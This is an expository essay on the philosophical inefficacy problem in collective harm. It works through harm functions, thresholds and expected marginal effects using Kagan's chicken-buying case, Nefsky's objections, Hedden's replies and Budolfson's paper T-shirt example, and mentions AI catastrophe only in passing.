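# Continuous and Threshold-Shaped Harm in Climate Change and AI Catastrophe

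## How one contribution relates to a large collective harm

Collective harm is harm that many people cause together, even though no single act seems to change the outcome. Drivers, airlines and power stations warm the climate, shoppers keep factory farms in business, and voters elect bad candidates. Yet it seems the outcome would be just as bad if one driver stayed home, one shopper didn't buy a chicken, or one voter didn't vote. Work that raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe may have the same structure, since many people contribute to it and perhaps no single contribution determines whether a catastrophe happens.

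Jonathan Glover set out the problem in a 1975 paper named after the excuse he was examining, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Parfit (1984) reworked one of Glover's cases in *Reasons and Persons* and wrote a chapter on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics.

The puzzle, which philosophers now often call the inefficacy problem, is most awkward for consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act right or wrong by its consequences. If my act changes nothing, a consequentialist seems to have no objection to it, even though acts of this kind are wrong only because of what they cause together. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky distinguishes two responses. The first denies that the act makes no difference, while the second grants that it makes none but holds that there is still a reason to refrain, for instance because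 joining in would be unfair. She doubts that appeals to fairness or to membership of a harmful group do much to solve the problem by themselves, because it is hard to see why either should matter if the act plays no part in causing the harm. Parfit's book offered a version of the appeal to groups: an act that harms no one may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He withdrew this claim four years later in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988).

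The argument that the act does make a difference relies more on arithmetic. It depends on the harm function, which gives the total harm for each total amount of contributions.

### Four harm functions

Suppose 100 people can each contribute once, and the harm totals 100 units if they all do. At least four quite different harm functions fit this description.

| Harm function | Harm at 25 | Harm at 50 | Harm at 75 | Harm at 100 | What one more contribution adds |
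|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | always 1 |
| Smooth curve (n²/100) | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 | 100 | from 0.01 (the first) to 1.99 (the last) |
| Staircase (a step at every 25th) | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | usually 0, sometimes 25 |
| Single step (at the 60th) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | usually 0, once 100 |

In Glover's best-known example, the harm grows in a straight line, at least when measured in beans. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return, notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, and each take one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the bandits still empty every plate, and each again eats 100 beans. Glover concluded that each bandit's harm counts as a fraction of the whole, not as zero. He called this the Principle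 of Divisibility, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper.

The harm from traffic is closer to the smooth curve. An extra car on an empty road delays nobody, but Parfit supposes that in heavy traffic it might delay a thousand people by two seconds each, a total of more than half an hour.

The staircase and the single step contain thresholds, which are totals at which one more contribution changes the outcome by a large step. A butcher who reorders chickens by the crate produces a staircase. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) illustrates a single step with a village that lives off a small lake. Each extra fish taken makes no difference to the stock's ability to recover, until somebody takes one too many and the stock collapses. Kagan calls cases with such steps triggering cases. The straight line and the staircase have the same values at all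 four totals in the table, so anyone who looks only at large changes in behaviour could not tell them apart, but they differ greatly in the effect of a single contribution.

A harm function cannot be flat at every point and still end higher than it began. Parfit's Drops of Water seems to describe one that does. A thousand people each pour a pint into a cart, which carries the water to a thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, yet all the pints together end his suffering. But the total change, H(1000) − H(0), is the sum of the thousand changes from one total to the next, so if every change were zero, the total change would be zero too. Kagan makes the same point about a torture victim whose pain depends on a thousand tiny switches. If the victim is asked after each switch whether he is in pain, he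 says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some switch. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, relies on the logic of "exactly as painful as": if each state were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. The victim's inability to tell two neighbouring states apart shows only that people are imperfect judges of their own pain.

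According to Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nefsky rejects this. She holds that any thresholds in the desert case are too vague for a single pint ever to make the difference, and that the argument from adding up is just the ancient paradox of the heap, which nobody has solved and which therefore cannot be used to refute anyone. Hedden himself finds two gaps in the argument. First, with infinitely many people, a disaster might occur only if infinitely many of them flip a switch, and then no single switch can matter. Second, two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal in value, in which case a series of steps can lead from good to bad without any step being for the worse. Calculating expected harm therefore requires a finite number of contributions and one definite number for the harm at each total.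 Elections and chicken orders plausibly meet both conditions, but it is less clear that pain does.

### Marginal and average effect

The marginal effect of a contribution is the difference it makes, given what everyone else does. The average effect is the total effect of all contributions divided by their number. When harm rises in a straight line with contributions, the two are always equal, which is probably why people so easily confuse them.

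Average and marginal effects can differ greatly when the harm occurs in a single step. If the step is at 60 contributors and all 100 people contribute, the average effect is 1 unit, but each person's marginal effect is zero because the harm would have been the same with 99 contributors. If exactly 60 contribute, each contribution is decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. Removing any one of them would prevent all the harm, so each person's marginal effect is 100 units. The 60 marginal effects add up to 6,000 units, which is 60 times the harm that occurred. The sum can exceed the harm because marginal effects are not shares of a total.

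Parfit's rescue missions give a fairly decisive reason to choose by an act's marginal effect rather than by one's share of the total result. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are ready to do it. If I join as a fifth, my share of the rescue is twenty lives, whereas by going elsewhere I could save ten people on my own. If I choose by share, I will join, and those ten people will die even though the miners didn't need my help. In a second version, only three others are available, so the miners will die without me, and I could save fifty people elsewhere. My share of the rescue is now 25 lives, so if I choose by share, I will save the fifty and let the hundred die. Kagan agrees that the 1/n share of a result has no particular connection with what one act changed, and he argues that a consequentialist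 should not appeal to it.

The puzzle is harder if a person's share of the total harm does not count, because most people then have a marginal effect of exactly zero when harm occurs at one threshold or a series of thresholds.

### The expected effect of one more contribution

However, people seldom know how many others will contribute, so they seldom know their marginal effect. They can estimate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Improbable outcomes matter if they are large enough. In Parfit's comparison, it may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but it is plainly unreasonable for a nuclear engineer to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

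Let N be the number of other people who contribute and H the harm function. If exactly n others contribute, one more contribution raises the harm from H(n) to H(n + 1). Weighting each such rise by its probability gives the general formula:

expected marginal effect = Σₙ P(N = n) × [H(n + 1) − H(n)]

If harm rises in a straight line, one more contribution adds 1 unit of harm, whatever anybody believes about how many others will contribute. On the smooth curve, those beliefs matter a little. One more contribution adds 0.81 units if 40 others contribute and 1.21 if 60 do, so someone who thinks the two cases equally likely expects to add the average, 1.01.

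For a single step of size B at the threshold T, every bracket is zero except the one at n = T − 1, and the formula shrinks to

expected marginal effect = B × P(N = T − 1)

When harm has a threshold, the expected harm from one person's contribution depends on how many others she believes will contribute. If 100 units of harm occur once 60 people contribute, her contribution makes a difference only if exactly 59 others contribute. If she thinks 40 and 60 others are equally likely, the expected harm from her contribution is zero. If she thinks 40 and 59 are equally likely, it is 50 units.

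The formula also assumes that my choice doesn't affect what others do, but sometimes it does. Venkatesh cites Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist considering a job in weapons research that another scientist will certainly take if he declines. The work goes ahead either way, so George's expected effect on it is zero, even though the job itself matters a great deal. Emissions under a cap-and-trade scheme are similar, because another firm can use the permits that one firm doesn't. Where this happens, one person's or firm's contribution raises the total by less than one full contribution, and the formula overstates its effect.

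### Why the gap has to be uniform

The location of the threshold is often uncertain as well. It then helps to consider the gap G = T − N, the distance from the total that others contribute (N) to the next threshold (T). If the gap is 1, one more contribution triggers the harm. If it is larger, one contribution is not enough. When there is only one threshold, a gap of zero or less means that others have already triggered the harm. The expected marginal effect of one contribution is therefore B × P(G = 1).

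Suppose the gap G can take m equally likely values, one of which is 1. Then P(G = 1) = 1/m, and the expected marginal effect is B/m, an equal share. On the staircase, with a step of 25 units at every 25th contribution, the gap to the next step is between 1 and 25. If each of these distances is equally likely, one contribution has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 units, so its expected effect is 1 unit, just as on the straight line. Parfit and Kagan rejected the equal share as a measure of what an act does, but here it is an estimate of the act's expected effect. Kagan's reply to the puzzle, that a small chance of triggering a large harm is as bad in expectation as a small certain harm, depends on this result.

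It also depends on the gap being uniformly distributed. Strictly, it requires only that P(G = 1) equal 1/m. An uneven distribution might meet this condition by chance, but nobody could count on it. In the earlier example of a single step of 100 units, if the gap is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20, the expected effect of one contribution is 5 units, five times the average effect when all 100 people contribute. If the gap is equally likely to be any number from 21 to 40, the expected effect is zero.

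Uncertainty about where a threshold lies does not guarantee that one more contribution has a chance of crossing it. For example, a visitor may know that a bridge collapses under too many cars but not how many it can carry, and think any limit from 51 to 150 equally likely. She also knows that the engineers measured the heaviest traffic the bridge would ever see and set the limit 20 cars above it. Her beliefs about the limit are spread evenly over a hundred values, but the chance that her own car brings the bridge down is zero, not 1 in 100, because the traffic always stays at least 20 cars below the limit. Hedden concedes in a footnote that someone may spread her beliefs evenly over the possible totals, and evenly over the possible thresholds, and still have good reason to think that the two are far apart.

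Independence rules such cases out. Suppose that T is equally likely to take any of m values no matter how many others contribute, and that N + 1 always falls within that range. Then P(N = T − 1) is the sum over n of P(N = n) × 1/m, which is 1/m, and the equal share follows. So uniform beliefs about the threshold are enough if learning the total would not change them. Whether ordinary people are in that position is an empirical question, and much of the dispute about Kagan's argument concerns it. Budolfson denies that the expected effect of one person's act equals the average effect of everyone's similar acts. Hedden answers that consumers, and even industry experts, know far too little about totals and thresholds to say how far apart they are.

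### Outcomes in degrees and probabilities in degrees

People often confuse whether an outcome comes in degrees with whether its probability changes smoothly with contributions. Climate change comes in degrees. It will occur whatever one person does, as Venkatesh notes, but its extent is not yet settled. An election is all or nothing, since the better candidate either wins or loses, but contributions to such an outcome need not be all or nothing themselves.

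Suppose a town will lose 1,000 houses to a flood unless volunteers stack enough rows of sandbags. Nobody knows how many rows it takes, and every number from 1 to 10 seems equally likely. The probability of a flood is 100 percent with no sandbags, 90 percent with one row, 80 percent with two, and so on down to zero with ten. A risk curve is the probability of catastrophe as a function of total effort to prevent it. Here it is a straight line, so each row saves 100 houses in expectation, even though the town will lose either all 1,000 houses or none.

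If T is the number of rows the wall needs, the risk after x rows is R(x) = P(T > x), and one more row lowers it by P(T = x + 1). The steepness of the risk curve at any point is the threshold density, which is the probability, per unit of contribution, that the threshold lies there. The curve depends on what people know. An engineer who has worked out that the wall needs exactly eight rows has a different curve for the same wall, with the risk at 100 percent up to the seventh row and zero from the eighth.

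A smooth risk curve can also be nearly flat at the point where someone contributes. Suppose the volunteers think a low wall is unlikely to be enough. They assign a probability of 1 percent to each number of rows from 1 to 5 being the number needed, and 19 percent to each number from 6 to 10. The average row still lowers the risk by ten percentage points, but the third row lowers it by only one point and saves 10 houses in expectation, while the eighth lowers it by 19 points and saves 190. If the evidence supports only a range of probability assignments (imprecise credences), the third row may not have a single expected value either.

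## Buying a chicken: harm that rises in many small steps

Buying a chicken is probably the easiest case for the reply that a small chance of a large harm is as bad as a small certain harm, because the thresholds are only a few purchases apart. Peter Singer used this reply to argue against eating meat in "Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism" (1980), as did Alastair Norcross in "Puppies, Pigs, and People" (2004). Kagan set out the arithmetic most fully, and also made the much bolder claim that every collective harm has thresholds.

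### An order for every 25 sales

Kagan assumes that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than a shopper enjoys eating it. If the butcher had the farm raise and slaughter another chicken after every sale, each purchase would therefore do more harm than good. Real butchers don't track their sales that closely, but they need some idea of them to know how much to order. So Kagan supposes that chickens come in crates of 25 and that the butcher orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 doesn't affect what he orders.

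A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing another 25 chickens to suffer, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken from the farm after every sale.

The threshold might be 50 or 144 sales instead of 25, and the butcher may not keep an exact count. If about T sales trigger an order for about T chickens, the shopper has about a 1 in T chance of triggering that order. The expected harm is about one chicken whatever T is, so she doesn't need to know T, but she does need some reason to think that the size of the order roughly matches the number of sales. Kagan's reason is that a butcher who ordered fewer chickens than he sold would run out, and one who ordered more would end up with a growing pile of rotting meat.

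Buying a chicken might do more harm than good even if production responds only weakly to purchases. Hedden points out that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, this holds even when a purchase adds only about a hundredth of a chicken to production.

In practice the butcher orders from a supplier, and Kagan suggests that the farm may increase its numbers only by a thousand or so at a time. Suppose it raises 1,000 more chickens for every 40 crates its customers order. A purchase then has a 1 in 25 chance of adding a crate, and the crate has a 1 in 40 chance of adding 1,000 chickens. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is still one chicken. A longer supply chain makes the chance smaller and the harm larger in the same proportion, provided that no link absorbs part of the demand. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson,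 2018) denies that real supply chains work this way.

### Why a shopper's place in the queue doesn't matter

Kagan first supposes that only every 25th purchase makes a difference. He imagines a light at the counter that is green until the butcher has sold 24 chickens, then flashes yellow, and flashes red when he sells the next. A shopper knows that buying on green will change nothing and that buying on yellow will condemn 25 more chickens.

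He then corrects this. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, all 25 purchases are decisive, because the butcher would not have ordered the extra crate if any one of them had not bought. If 150 people buy, he orders six crates, and he would have ordered five if any one of the 150 had not bought. If 67 people buy, he orders two crates, and he would also have ordered two for 66, so no single purchase is decisive. Even the 50th, which turned the light red, makes no difference, because without it the next customer would have turned the light red instead.

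A shopper's purchase is therefore decisive only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Without special information, she has no reason to think a multiple of 25 is more or less likely than a total that leaves any other particular remainder, so her chance of being decisive is still 1 in 25.

The correction leaves the expected harm unchanged. When 150 people buy, each purchase has a marginal effect of 25 chickens, but when 149 people buy, each has none. If every total from 126 to 150 is equally likely, a shopper's marginal effect is 25 chickens when the total is 150 and zero in the other 24 cases, for an average of one chicken.

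### The phone call

Kagan accepts that the argument fails for a shopper who knows that his purchase won't trigger another order. He imagines having proof that the butcher orders more chickens only when sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. His own purchase would bring the total to 67, so its expected harm is zero. Since he would also enjoy his dinner, a consequentialist has no objection unless the purchase encourages other people to eat chicken. Kagan expects some readers to find this disappointing, but he thinks consequentialists should accept it.

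If the Friends had instead counted 74 other buyers, his purchase would have brought the total to 75, and its expected harm would have jumped from one chicken to 25. Before the call, he has a 1 in 25 chance of hearing that his purchase will complete a group of 25 and a 24 in 25 chance of hearing that it is harmless, so the expected harm averaged over the possible calls is still one chicken. Hedden's general point is that the more someone learns about the thresholds and other people's behaviour, the lower the expected effect of her act will probably become, except in the rare case where she turns out to be right at a threshold. Until a shopper has that information, she can't excuse herself by saying that a better-informed person would probably find her purchase harmless.

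### How uncertain the shopper has to be

Most shoppers know something, for instance that the shop sells about 150 chickens on a Saturday. This hardly matters, because the thresholds repeat. The expected harm of her purchase is

25 × [P(25) + P(50) + P(75) + …]

where P(25) is the probability that the day's total, including her own chicken, is 25, and so on. If neighbouring totals are about equally likely, each multiple of 25 has about one twenty-fifth of the probability of the 25 totals around it. The probabilities in the brackets then add up to about 1/25, wherever the forecast is centred. If she overestimates the day's sales by 100, she may give too little probability to a total of 150 and too much to a total of 250, but these errors cancel. With a single threshold, nothing would cancel them.

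The forecast doesn't have to be very wide. The table gives the expected harm, in chickens, for bell-curve forecasts of different widths.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Centred halfway between two multiples of 25 | Centred on a multiple of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chickens | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 chickens | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 chickens | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 25 chickens | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If an average of 150 customers a day each decide independently to buy a chicken, the standard deviation of the day's total is about 12. So even someone who knew the shop's average sales exactly would calculate an expected harm within about 2 percent of the harm of one chicken. Her estimate would change much only if she could predict the day's sales to within a few chickens, and it could then rise or fall.

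Whether a buyer's expected effect is an equal share of the total depends on how wide her sales forecast is compared with the distance between thresholds. A standard deviation of 10 is wide enough when the butcher orders after every 25 sales, but it would be far too narrow if he ordered only after every 1,000. A buyer who expected sales of about 500 could then be practically certain that her purchase would change nothing. Her expected effect would be an equal share again only if her forecast were correspondingly wider.

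A wide forecast is also not enough if the totals cluster. Suppose the butcher puts out whole crates each morning, as many as he can get, and marks down the last few chickens each evening so that he always sells out. If a shopper doesn't buy a chicken, a bargain hunter will, and the butcher's next order stays the same. The formula still seems to give an expected harm of 25 chickens, because the total is a multiple of 25 every day. But the formula assumes that her choice doesn't affect what other people do, and here it does.

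### A machine with a thousand switches

Kagan thinks there are two basic ways in which many acts could together do harm even though each seems to make no difference. In triggering cases, like the butcher's, most acts change nothing and a few change a lot. In what he calls imperceptible difference cases, every act changes something, but by too little for anyone to notice. For example, a factory with a tall chimney might scatter its smoke so widely that nobody ever has more than one of its particles in view, yet thousands of such factories together turn the sky grey. The appeal to expected harm works only if a single act has some chance of making a difference that matters. If only the sky's appearance matters, and one particle never changes it, there is no such chance.

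Parfit held that a harm can be real even if nobody can perceive it. Kagan allows that this may be true of some harms but finds it hard to believe of pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He instead denies that the troublesome cases exist. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) similarly argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that it hardly matters for expected value which is true.

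Kagan's test case is a torture machine adapted from Parfit. A thousand people each control one switch, and each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to notice. With 778 switches on, the victim is in considerable pain, but he can't tell the difference from 777. Kagan argues that the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must still change at some switch.

Kagan suggests that at some switch the victim might hesitate for the first time, or report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. He doesn't expect the answer to jump from a confident no to a confident yes. The victim can easily miss such a small difference when he compares two neighbouring states directly. He may find that 67 switches feel the same as 66, but that only 67 feels different from no current. Because the victim is spontaneously reporting how he feels, Kagan infers that a difference in the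 reports is a difference in the pain. Kagan concludes that every collective harm is a triggering case, and that this is a conceptual truth no experiment could overturn.

### Nefsky's reply

Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year, 2011. In her version of the machine, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. According to Hedden, Nefsky argues that the victim's reports might respond to tissue damage as well as pain, so his answer could change at some notch even though he felt exactly the same. She adds that even if some notch feels different from the one before, Kagan hasn't shown that it feels worse. Both objections seem right. Kagan could stipulate that the victim responds only to his feelings, but then, as Hedden remarks, the reports would add nothing to the argument.

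Her other main objection, from vagueness, rests on the paradox of the heap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out in full. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap. If "in pain" is vague in the same way, there may be no particular notch at which the pain begins. Kagan says in a footnote that he isn't trying to solve the paradox. Someone who holds that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap can still agree that one grain sometimes makes a perceptible difference.

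Nefsky also has an example that doesn't depend on anyone's sensations, so asking people how they feel can't reveal a threshold. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of water, and the fair outcome is to divide it about evenly. Giving one side a few more drops doesn't make the division unfair, or even less fair in a sense that matters, but giving it enough extra drops makes the division plainly unfair.

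*What Is the Point of Helping?* calls the approach of Kagan and Norcross untenable because of Nefsky's objections. This seems too strong, at least for chickens. The butcher orders whole crates, and it isn't vague whether he ordered six or seven, so her points about pain, fairness and vagueness don't affect that calculation.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings but thinks that Nefsky hasn't shown Kagan's conclusion to be false. He considers three leading theories of vagueness. One holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, another adds a third truth value between true and false, and the last counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Gunnemyr argues that all three imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. But the threshold may be imperceptible,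 and if only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, crossing it may do no harm that counts. Gunnemyr also doesn't think that Kagan can always rely on comparing two neighbouring states with a third.

### Hedden's repair

Hedden relies only on the logic of "exactly as painful as", not on the reports. He adds that a difference in pain can matter even if the victim doesn't notice it. Suppose an animal feels pains of different strengths but can't make judgments about them. It can't tell its pains apart, but a severe pain is still worse for it than a slight one. If that is right, Gunnemyr's worry about imperceptible thresholds is much weaker.

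Hedden answers the objection from vagueness by separating whether a state is painful from how painful it is. Even if no single switch takes the victim from "not painful" to "painful", a switch can still make a state slightly more painful than the one before, which is enough for expected harm. He suggests that people find it plausible that neighbouring states are exactly as painful as each other only because they don't distinguish this from being almost exactly as painful. He applies the same logic to the water, since "exactly as fair as" should work like "exactly as painful as". That is less persuasive, because someone who thinks fairness requires only a roughly even division will deny that a single drop can make the division less fair. Hedden admits, in answering a related objection from the philosopher Larry Temkin, that disputes about how such comparisons work are hard to settle.

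Nefsky also has doubts about cases where thresholds do exist. In a later survey article, discussed in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she observes that appeals to expected value rely on either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny difference. But Hedden notes that expected value theory sets no minimum probability below which a possible harm stops counting. A critic who wants to ignore such chances needs a different theory of rational choice, and would have to explain why a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is less serious than one certain death.

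### Reasons without a threshold

Nefsky argues in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, also tries to do without thresholds. It argues that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any part in causing the harm. A person still has a reason to refrain if her act makes the harm more secure, which means, roughly, that the harm could more easily have failed to occur without it. With 778 switches on, for example, more torturers would have to hold back to spare the victim than with 777. But security is not an amount of expected harm, so it doesn't give a shopper a weight to set against the pleasure of a chicken dinner.

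Hedden has another argument that keeps expected value and doesn't require any single switch to make things worse. Suppose one of the thousand torturers thinks the number of others who flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. If she doesn't flip hers, the number of switches on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. If she does, it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Each number from 1 to 999 has the same probability either way, so these outcomes cancel. Flipping her switch only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the full torture. The expected harm of flipping is therefore a thousandth of the harm of the full torture, however much pain the numbers in between cause.

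Hedden applies this reasoning to a machine whose current alternates between causing burning and throbbing pain, each slightly more intense than the last. He supposes that neighbouring states are on a par, so no single switch makes things worse. Flipping a switch is still wrong by this reasoning if the torturer is completely uncertain about what the other torturers will do.

This forecast is extreme, though, because the torturer has to think it just as likely that nobody else flips as that exactly 500 people do. A shopper only needs the 25 possible remainders to be about equally likely, and they will be under any moderately uncertain forecast of sales. Hedden grants that when the torturer knows more about what the others will do, the verdict on the burning and throbbing machine depends on the details of her forecast and on how many of the outcomes are on a par.

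## The paper T-shirt seller: a step far from where sales usually fall

The butcher's customer should expect her purchase to do about an equal share of the harm because she can't tell how close the day's sales are to triggering the next order. Budolfson describes a business whose customers do have this information. Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement, with a slogan supporting consequentialism, and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month, far more than he is likely to sell, and a neighbour buys the leftovers to burn in his stove. For many years sales have stayed between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If sales ever pass 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 shirts the next month instead.

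The 18,001st sale would cause Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. Budolfson argues that a customer who knows all this should still expect her purchase to add essentially none, because there is practically no chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy a shirt. On his view, she would be wrong to give herself a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts and conclude that she adds one in expectation. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree with him about Richard but argue that real chicken buyers are in a very different position.

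### Two arguments for an equal share

Budolfson uses the paper T-shirt case to challenge two forms of argument that he finds in Singer, Norcross and Kagan. In the first, someone knows that up to n more people will act in a certain way, but not how many will. She also knows that n such acts would together have an effect E. The conclusion is that the expected effect of her own act is E/n.

Suppose Richard's customer knows that up to 5,000 more people than usual might buy a shirt this month, and that 5,000 more purchases would add 5,000 shirts. Both premises are true, but the conclusion that her own purchase adds one shirt is false. The argument is invalid because it also needs the premise that every number of extra buyers is equally likely. She knows that premise is false, since 200 extra buyers would be normal and 3,000 would be unheard of.

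The other argument's premises are that the acts have an average effect of E/n and that the customer has no further evidence about the effect of her own act. Its conclusion is that the expected effect of her act is E/n. Budolfson allows that this may be a reasonable way to think for someone who knows only the average. But the second premise is false here, because Richard's sales record and his rule for printing give the customer plenty of further evidence.

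### How the forecast changes the expected effect

Budolfson doesn't put probabilities on Richard's sales, so these numbers are only illustrations. Suppose sales to other people follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. About 95 percent of months then fall between 14,000 and 16,000, which is if anything too much variation for a business that has stayed within that range for years. Her purchase is decisive only if exactly 18,000 other people buy, which has about a 1 in 82 billion chance. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 shirts.

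With a standard deviation of 2,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 15,000 and the expected effect to about 0.3 shirts. The threshold and average sales are unchanged, but the wider forecast makes the expected effect about five million times as large.

The table gives the expected number of extra shirts for several forecasts.

| Mean sales to others | Standard deviation 500 | Standard deviation 1,000 | Standard deviation 2,000 |
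|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 16,000 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 17,000 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 18,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the customer expects sales to be right at the threshold. If her forecast is also narrow, her purchase adds four shirts in expectation, four times the equal share. A wider forecast raises the expected effect in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row.

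The expected effects of individual purchases, high and low, must add up to the total effect. Suppose a fan club gradually raises expected sales from 15,000 to 21,000, with a standard deviation of 500 throughout. Richard is then practically certain to print 5,000 more shirts, so the club's 6,000 purchases have added about 0.8 shirts each on average. The first purchase added almost nothing, and those around the 3,000th added about four shirts each. Isaacs and colleagues argue similarly that if a million extra chicken purchases have a large total effect, they can't all have especially small individual effects.

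People can easily exaggerate how much an uneven forecast lowers the expected effect of a purchase. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens only when he has sold 23 in a day. The number that other people buy has the same distribution as the total of two twelve-sided dice, so days with 22 or more sales are rare. One more purchase triggers the order only if other people buy exactly 22, which has a probability of 3/144, so it adds 25 × 3/144, or about half a chicken, in expectation. Michaelson's conclusion that buying a chicken is far less bad in expectation than killing one therefore exaggerates the difference. If the butcher reordered after 14 sales instead, one purchase would add about two chickens in expectation, because 13 is the most common total of the dice.

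### If the forecast itself may be wrong

An expected effect of 0.00000006 shirts requires extraordinary confidence in the bell curve. Suppose Richard's customer gives a credence of 1 percent to the forecast being wrong, and thinks that in that case any total from 0 to 30,000 is equally likely. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy is then at least 0.01 × 1/30,001, and the expected effect is at least

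0.01 × 5,000 × 1/30,001 ≈ 0.0017 shirts

or roughly 0.002. That is more than 27,000 times the figure she had without the doubt. The other 99 percent of her credence adds practically nothing, so even a much narrower bell curve would not bring the total down any further. Her doubt about the forecast sets a floor under the expected effect.

She can doubt whether next month will be like the past, perhaps because a celebrity might wear the shirt. But if the only change she can imagine is a collapse in sales, her doubt adds nothing, because Richard's one threshold lies above his usual sales. She also can't seriously think that sales have been scattered between 0 and 30,000 all along, because years of sales between 14,000 and 16,000 would then be an absurd coincidence.

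The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises a doubt of this kind about meat in his blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*. Budolfson's argument assumes that consumption is stable or at least easy to predict, but campaigns against factory farming may change how much meat people eat. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons can reasonably be unsure how many others will soon do the same. Such a campaign would lower sales, so it matters only if producers also have thresholds below their present sales. They presumably do, since they would cut production if enough people stopped buying meat.

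A floor of 0.0017 shirts is still low. Hedden considers a purchase wrong even if it adds only a hundredth of a chicken. If printing shirts were harmful, the harm of one shirt would have to be about 600 times the customer's enjoyment for a floor of 0.0017 to give her a reason not to buy. To raise the floor to a hundredth of a shirt, she would need a credence of about 6 percent that the forecast was wrong.

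The floor on the expected effect is considerably higher for a chicken restaurant invented by the philosopher Andrew Chignell and discussed by Isaacs and colleagues. The restaurant orders a million chickens a month and keeps its order the same as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches. Its sales have stayed in that range every month for ten years. If they fall below it, the restaurant cuts its order by 5,000 chickens, and it has similar thresholds at every further 100,000 sandwiches. Isaacs and colleagues put the expected effect of buying a whole chicken's worth of sandwiches at more than 0.08 chickens, but they don't show their calculation. They add that a hundred years of unchanged orders would make a better example for Budolfson's side.

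### Buffers between the shopper and the farm

Budolfson thinks people who buy meat or electricity are in much the same position as Richard's customer. Some meat passes its sell-by date at the wholesaler or the supermarket and ends up as dog food or animal feed. He calls this slack a buffer, because it can absorb a small change in sales before the change reaches a farm. His argument requires only that every stage reliably has a buffer, even a small one, so that the chance of a single purchase getting through all of them becomes almost infinitesimal.

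He also argues that even if the purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by one cent, the effect would be small. Ranchers tend to raise as many animals as their land and money allow, and many respond to bad conditions by feeding the herd less, so a cent would hardly change how many cattle they breed. The purchase would then lack the large effect that, in Kagan's argument, makes up for the small chance of making a difference.

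Hedden replies that this holds only in the short run. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money next year and may persuade some to raise sheep instead. He also says that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them. If crossing a threshold then has a correspondingly larger effect, the expected effect stays the same.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, accept that the marginal effect can differ from the average effect. But they distinguish stock that has to run out before anyone reorders, which is part of the threshold, from waste that stays the same whatever people buy. A shopper can't tell from either one how close she is to a threshold.

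This seems right about shoppers who know only that there is waste. In Budolfson's example, Richard's customer also knows the threshold and the usual sales. Richard has a reason to keep the two apart, since he wants to have enough shirts in an ordinary month. Hedden sees little reason to expect the same of chicken farming, where many producers act independently and none can set total output.

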